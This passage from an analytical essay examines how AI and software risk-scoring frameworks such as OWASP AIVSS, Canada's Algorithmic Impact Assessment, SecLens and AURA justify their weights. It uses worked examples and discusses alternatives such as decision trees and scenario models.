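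Sensitivity analysis also tests only what the analyst varies. A category that the panel left off its list, such as discrimination, is missing from every sampled set of weights. If assessors underrated C's competitors, that error affects the results under every set. The classifier test of the OWASP incident ranking had the same limitation.

C ranks first whether misuse has a weight of 0.5 or 0.3, but the choice of weight can matter a great deal for other decisions. If the organisation also uses the panel's weights to divide 1,000 hours of testing, misuse gets 500 hours with a weight of 0.5 and 300 with a weight of 0.3.

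## Defending weights that cannot be fully validated

An organisation dividing 1,000 hours of testing among risks has to set a weight for misuse before anyone can fully validate it. Framework developers usually defend such weights by citing the panel's expertise, a written procedure, the people they consulted, users' freedom to change the numbers, or a promise to revise them. These defences support different claims, and none supports every claim that a weight implies.

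### Expertise and procedure

OWASP lists a review board for AIVSS that includes the head of NIST's AI risk framework, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chiefs of Stanford and Harvard. It also drew on more than 1,000 public comments on an earlier version, so the ten factors probably don't leave out anything obvious. But OWASP describes the board's role as strategic guidance and expert oversight, which doesn't show that anyone checked whether opacity deserves the same weight as autonomy.

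Expertise is a better defence of the probability in a weight than of the loss, provided the experts have shown that they forecast well.

A written procedure lets outsiders see how the developers reached their numbers. In *SecLens*, Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) score language models on how well they find security flaws in code, using different weights for different jobs. They studied job descriptions and industry frameworks, chose 12 to 16 measurements for each job, and divided 80 points among them, then verified only that the points added up to 80. But someone else could follow the same steps and give 6 points to a measurement that they gave 12.

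### Official practice

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to decide how much oversight an automated decision system needs. Answers about risks add risk points, and answers about safeguards add mitigation points. The tool takes 15% off the system's risk score if the department gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels require more outside review and human involvement.

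A system with 80% of the risk points is in Level IV, the highest. It stays there with 79% of the mitigation points, but with 80% its score falls to 68% and it drops to Level III, so a single answer about safeguards can remove some of the oversight.

The Treasury Board, which is responsible for the tool, says it weights each question by how much risk the question introduces or mitigates, and that it consulted people inside and outside government. This does not explain why an answer earns three points instead of two, or why good safeguards take 15% off the score. AIVSS takes off 33% for strong safeguards. Canada's stronger defence is that departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can dispute the answers.

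US bank regulators have asked for more than a procedure. The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guided banks from 2011 until SR 26-2 replaced it in 2026. It treated a method as a model even if all the inputs came from expert judgment, as long as the output was a number, so it would have covered the panel's formula in the running example. Regulators would have expected a bank using that formula to monitor it, compare its results with actual outcomes, and have independent people challenge it.

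Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that traditional bank oversight is a poor fit for AI agents because it assumes a model stays the same between reviews. A provider can update the language model behind an agent without the bank changing anything. They propose a score for agents that includes a rating from 1 to 10 for potential harm. Agents that only look up information get a 1, those whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker get a 5, and those that can trade without confirmation get a 10.

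The business owner assigns this rating and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The second signature is useful because the owner has a reason to choose a low number. Agents in the top risk tier need tests against attacks and at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while those in the lowest tier need only checks on their outputs. The signatures identify who is accountable for the rating, but they are not evidence that an agent rated 5 could do half as much damage as one rated 10.

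### The people consulted

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. If a framework used that panel's opinions to decide how bad each harm is, experts would be deciding for the people most likely to be harmed. Consulting those people gives the loss figures a legitimacy that expertise can't provide, but it doesn't make probability estimates more accurate.

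Legitimacy and accuracy can also conflict. Jackson and colleagues, in a paper from a workshop on AI risk modelling, note that policymakers may distrust estimates from language models even when these match or beat human forecasts. They also warn that broad participation makes agreement harder and invites strategic pressure. Their example is the UN's climate panel, where governments with an interest in low risk estimates can influence a consensus-based process. AI developers would have similar incentives. Framework developers can limit the problem by consulting widely about losses and leaving the probabilities to people whose forecasts can be checked.

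### Weights that users can change

Letting users set their own weights is a good defence when the weights express the users' priorities. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) presents a framework for scoring the actions of AI agents in which users can change nearly everything. As an example, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal concerns such as privacy, 40% to concerns specific to an industry, and 10% to those specific to an action, but they give no reason for these numbers.

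In the case study, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to a website. The action scores 58 out of 100, so the agent pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user. Under the sample thresholds, it would have to refer the action to a human at 60. Consent scores 80, the highest of any concern. If the operator moved a tenth of the total weight to consent, taking it proportionally from every concern, the overall score would rise to 60.2.

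An operator who finds referrals annoying could just as easily lower the weight on consent, which would save the operator time but leave the person whose details the agent submits to bear the risk. Adjustable weights are therefore easiest to defend when the person adjusting them would also suffer the harm. They are harder to defend when they include a probability, because an organisation's risk tolerance doesn't affect how often attackers succeed.

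### The provisional floor in AIVSS

OWASP calls its mitigation factor of 0.67 for strong safeguards a "provisional anchor". It says that the framework's designers set the number by consensus, and that it will calibrate the number as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

This is more candid than presenting 0.67 as a finding, but OWASP's stated reasoning doesn't lead to that number. OWASP argues that no safeguard can remove all the risk that an agent's abilities add, which supports a factor above zero but would support 0.5 or 0.9 equally well. The factor also reduces the whole score, including the part from the original software flaw. If it applied only to the part that the agent's abilities add, strong safeguards would lower the score in OWASP's supply-chain case from 9.7 to 9.6, not to 6.5.

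The choice of number has a large effect. The table shows how many of OWASP's ten worked cases would still rate High if they all had strong safeguards.

| Factor for strong safeguards | Cases rated High |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 8 |

The tipping point is just under 0.70, so a small upward revision would let flaws behind strong safeguards rate High again.

Calibration will also be hard because AIVSS scores are not proportional to harm. If organisations report that strong safeguards stop 90% of attacks, that doesn't show whether a score of 9.7 should fall to 6.5 or to 1.0. OWASP would first have to define what a one-third reduction in the score means. Organisations may also report their successes more readily than their failures.

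A provisional number can become permanent simply because people build on it. OWASP's template for machine-readable reports sets 0.67 as the minimum value, so software that follows the template would reject a lower one. A firmer commitment would include a date for the first review and the results that would raise or lower the number. With those additions, calling 0.67 provisional would be a good defence of using it for now, though not evidence that it is right.

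### When different roles need different weights

SecLens is a useful test of when people can reasonably disagree about weights, because it scores language models for different roles that all draw on the same 35 measurements. Halder and colleagues gave 12 models 406 pieces of code, half with a known security flaw and half with the flaw fixed. They then scored each model for five roles, including chief information security officer and head of engineering.

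The head of engineering gives 12 of the 80 points to precision, the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and 5 to recall, the share of real flaws it finds. The security officer gives 6 to precision and 8 to recall, plus 18 to two measures of how well the model catches serious flaws. Qwen3-Coder gives few warnings, but they are usually right. It scores 76.3 (an A) under the head of engineering's weights and 45.2 (a D) under the security officer's.

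Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because false alarms waste the engineers' time, while the security officer has to answer for flaws that nobody caught. If they would still disagree after accepting the same facts about how often missed flaws lead to attacks and how much time each false alarm wastes, they differ over values or responsibilities, and separate scores show that difference honestly.

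People who disagree about a weight may not accept the same facts. Halder and colleagues justify the weight on precision partly by saying that false positives erode developers' trust, which a company could check by watching whether its developers start to ignore warnings. Suppose one scanner finds 80 of 100 flaws and raises 60 false alarms, while another finds 20 and raises 2. The first misses 60 fewer flaws but raises 58 more false alarms, so it is better for the company as long as a missed flaw does at least as much harm on average as a false alarm. Two managers who disagree about which scanner to buy may be disagreeing about how those harms compare, and giving each manager a separate score would hide that.

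The measurements also contain some empirical assumptions, which changing a role's weights can't affect. One of the security officer's main measures counts a critical flaw four times, a high-severity flaw three times, a medium one twice and a low one once. The test has 25 critical flaws, 74 high, 83 medium and 21 low. A model that missed every critical flaw and found all the others would still score 80% on this measure, while one that missed only the medium flaws would score 67%. If critical flaws typically cause 40 times the damage of low ones, and the other weights stay the same, the first model should score 29%.

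Missing data also inflated the gap between the roles. In these tests, the models saw a single piece of code and didn't have to locate the flaw in a file, so two of the engineering measurements didn't apply. A third was missing because nobody had recorded Qwen3-Coder's costs. Together, the three carry 25 of the head of engineering's 80 points, and the formula spreads that weight over the remaining measurements. In a second set of tests, models had to search a whole code repository, so the location measurements were available. Qwen3-Coder then scored 53.2 for the head of engineering and 48.9 for the security officer, and the gap shrank from 31 points to 4. The different task may explain some of that change, but the 31-point gap clearly reflects more than the difference between the two roles' priorities.

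Even a weight that expresses only values can be wrong by its owner's standards. For example, a head of engineering might well change the weights after learning that the A had gone to a scanner that misses nearly every flaw.

### Alternatives to a single score

A framework can also avoid publishing a weighted total. The main alternatives remove some judgments, but they move others to places where critics may not look.

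| Alternative | Judgment it removes | Judgments it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | How much each category counts in a total | The reader weighs the categories |
| Tiers | Small differences within a tier | Developers choose the boundaries |
| Decision tree | Coefficients and distances between ratings | Developers choose the questions and the outcome of each path |
| Scenario model | Category weights | Modellers choose the scenarios, their structure and the price of each harm |

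Separate scores preserve the most information. MIT plots the 24 risks from the Delphi study by severity and by likelihood of significant harm, without combining the two into a total. In the running example, separate scores would show that system A is worse on misuse and system B is worse on leakage and failure. Anyone who has to decide which system to start with still needs to weigh those differences, and may do so without writing the weights down.

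A framework can also publish a risk profile alongside the total score. AURA reports how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two systems that tied at 5.0 under the panel's weights would get very different results on this scale: 100 for the one that scores 10 on misuse alone, and 0 for the one that scores 5 on everything. A reviewer could then see that the systems differ, though not which is worse.

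Tiers can prevent a low score in one category from making up for a high one in another. If the panel put every system with a score of 8 or more in any category into the top tier, system A would be in it and system B would not. If the limit were 7, both would be. The panel would then have to defend the limit instead of the weights, but non-specialists could follow that argument more easily.

Decision trees use questions instead of arithmetic. The best known in software security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, analysts assess whether attackers already exploit a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how badly it would affect the organisation's mission and the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions, ranging from keeping track of the flaw to acting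 on it as soon as possible.

The designers had to choose an instruction for each of the 36 possible combinations of answers, but nobody has to decide how many points a question is worth. A question that changes the instruction on many paths has more influence than one that changes it on few, much as if it had a larger weight. The advantage is that a critic can object to one path without disputing the rest. OWASP is working on SSVC trees for AI agents, for use with AIVSS scores. If a tree takes the AIVSS severity level as one of its answers, it will inherit the equal weights and the 0.67.

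Scenario models go furthest in removing category weights because they express every harm in the same unit, such as dollars per year, but someone still has to choose the scenarios. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's cyberattack models, the modellers picked nine scenarios using rules of thumb, such as how common each attack had been, and refined the list with four cybersecurity experts. An omitted scenario adds nothing to the total, just like a category left off a panel's list. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help people compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

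The workshop's participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model can represent an attack more faithfully, but it needs data that often doesn't exist, and the extra precision may be false. The field has no agreed structure for these models either, so two teams can model the same attack in ways that are hard to compare.

Dependence between the steps of an attack is a particularly serious problem. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 50% of the time. Modelling the dependence takes a lot of work because ten inputs form 45 pairs, and each may need another expert judgment.

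Jackson and colleagues favour running several models and comparing them. They argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, and that models can agree on which safeguard works best even when their damage estimates differ. This is reasonable if the models' errors are mostly independent, but agreement is much weaker evidence if the models share experts or data. Combining the models into one estimate also means setting weights again, this time for the models. Weather forecasters can base such weights on past performance, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

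Scenario models still have an advantage over weighted scores. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a defender of the approach argues that an explicit structure makes disagreements clear. A critic can dispute the estimated chance that an attacker gets into a network, and researchers can test some such estimates separately. Jackson and colleagues suggest running randomised trials to measure how much a model helps novice hackers, then comparing the results with a risk model's estimates before adding those results to the risk model. But their paper covers only catastrophic misuse and some loss-of-control risks. A company that also needs to score discrimination would need another method.

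### A justification for one weight

A panel that keeps its weighted score can be similarly open by publishing the reasoning behind each weight. The table shows how the panel in the running example could justify its weight of 0.5 on misuse. The details are invented, and the probabilities and losses come from the panel's earlier table.

| Question | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| What does the weight claim? | If a system scores 10 in every category, misuse accounts for half of its expected yearly loss. The weight is not a rule for dividing testing hours. |
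| Who set it, and how? | Eight outside security experts, tested on calibration questions, put the yearly probability of an attack at 0.02. Sixty customers judged one attack as bad as 50 system failures. An analyst calculated the weight from these figures and those for the other categories. |
| What evidence did they use? | The experts used public incident reports and capability tests up to June 2026. The customers used written descriptions of each harm. |
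| How uncertain is it? | The probability could be 0.01 to 0.03 and the loss 30 to 70, so the weight could be 0.23 to 0.68. |
| What evidence did they hold back? | An insurer will provide the next 12 months of claims for 400 other systems with an average misuse score of 5. |

The panel writes down its prediction before it sees the claims. A probability of 0.02 at a score of 10 implies 0.01 at a score of 5, so the panel expects four attacks on the 400 systems. A critic who accepts the loss figures but prefers a weight of 0.3 must think the probability at a score of 10 is about 0.009, and so expect 1.7 attacks. If attacks are independent and the insurer records them all, four attacks would favour the panel by about 3 to 1, and zero attacks would favour the critic by about 10 to 1. Two or three attacks would be only weak evidence for either side. The number of attacks cannot test the customers'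 judgment that one attack is as bad as 50 failures.

The tipping points depend on the decision. With the other figures fixed, system A overtakes system B when the probability of an attack passes 0.021, which raises the weight to 0.512. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, so the panel should treat A and B as tied. The decision to give both systems a standard review, which applies to scores from 4 to 7, is much less sensitive to the weight. B gets that review anywhere in the panel's range of weights. A would lose it only if the weight fell below 0.29, so the decision would stand even if the critic's 0.3 were right. But the panel's range goes down to 0.23, so the panel should still say that A's review could change.

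The panel also lists what would make it revise the weight. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally thought that new evidence, and not just the calendar, should trigger updates. The panel's triggers could be a new model that completes a step of an attack that earlier models could not, a documented series of attacks, or a surprising number of claims. A new customer survey could also change the weight. If customers came to consider one attack only as bad as 25 failures, the weight would fall to 0.33, even if the experts' probability stayed the same. If the panel uses the insurer's claims to revise the probability, it will need the following year's claims to test the new weight.
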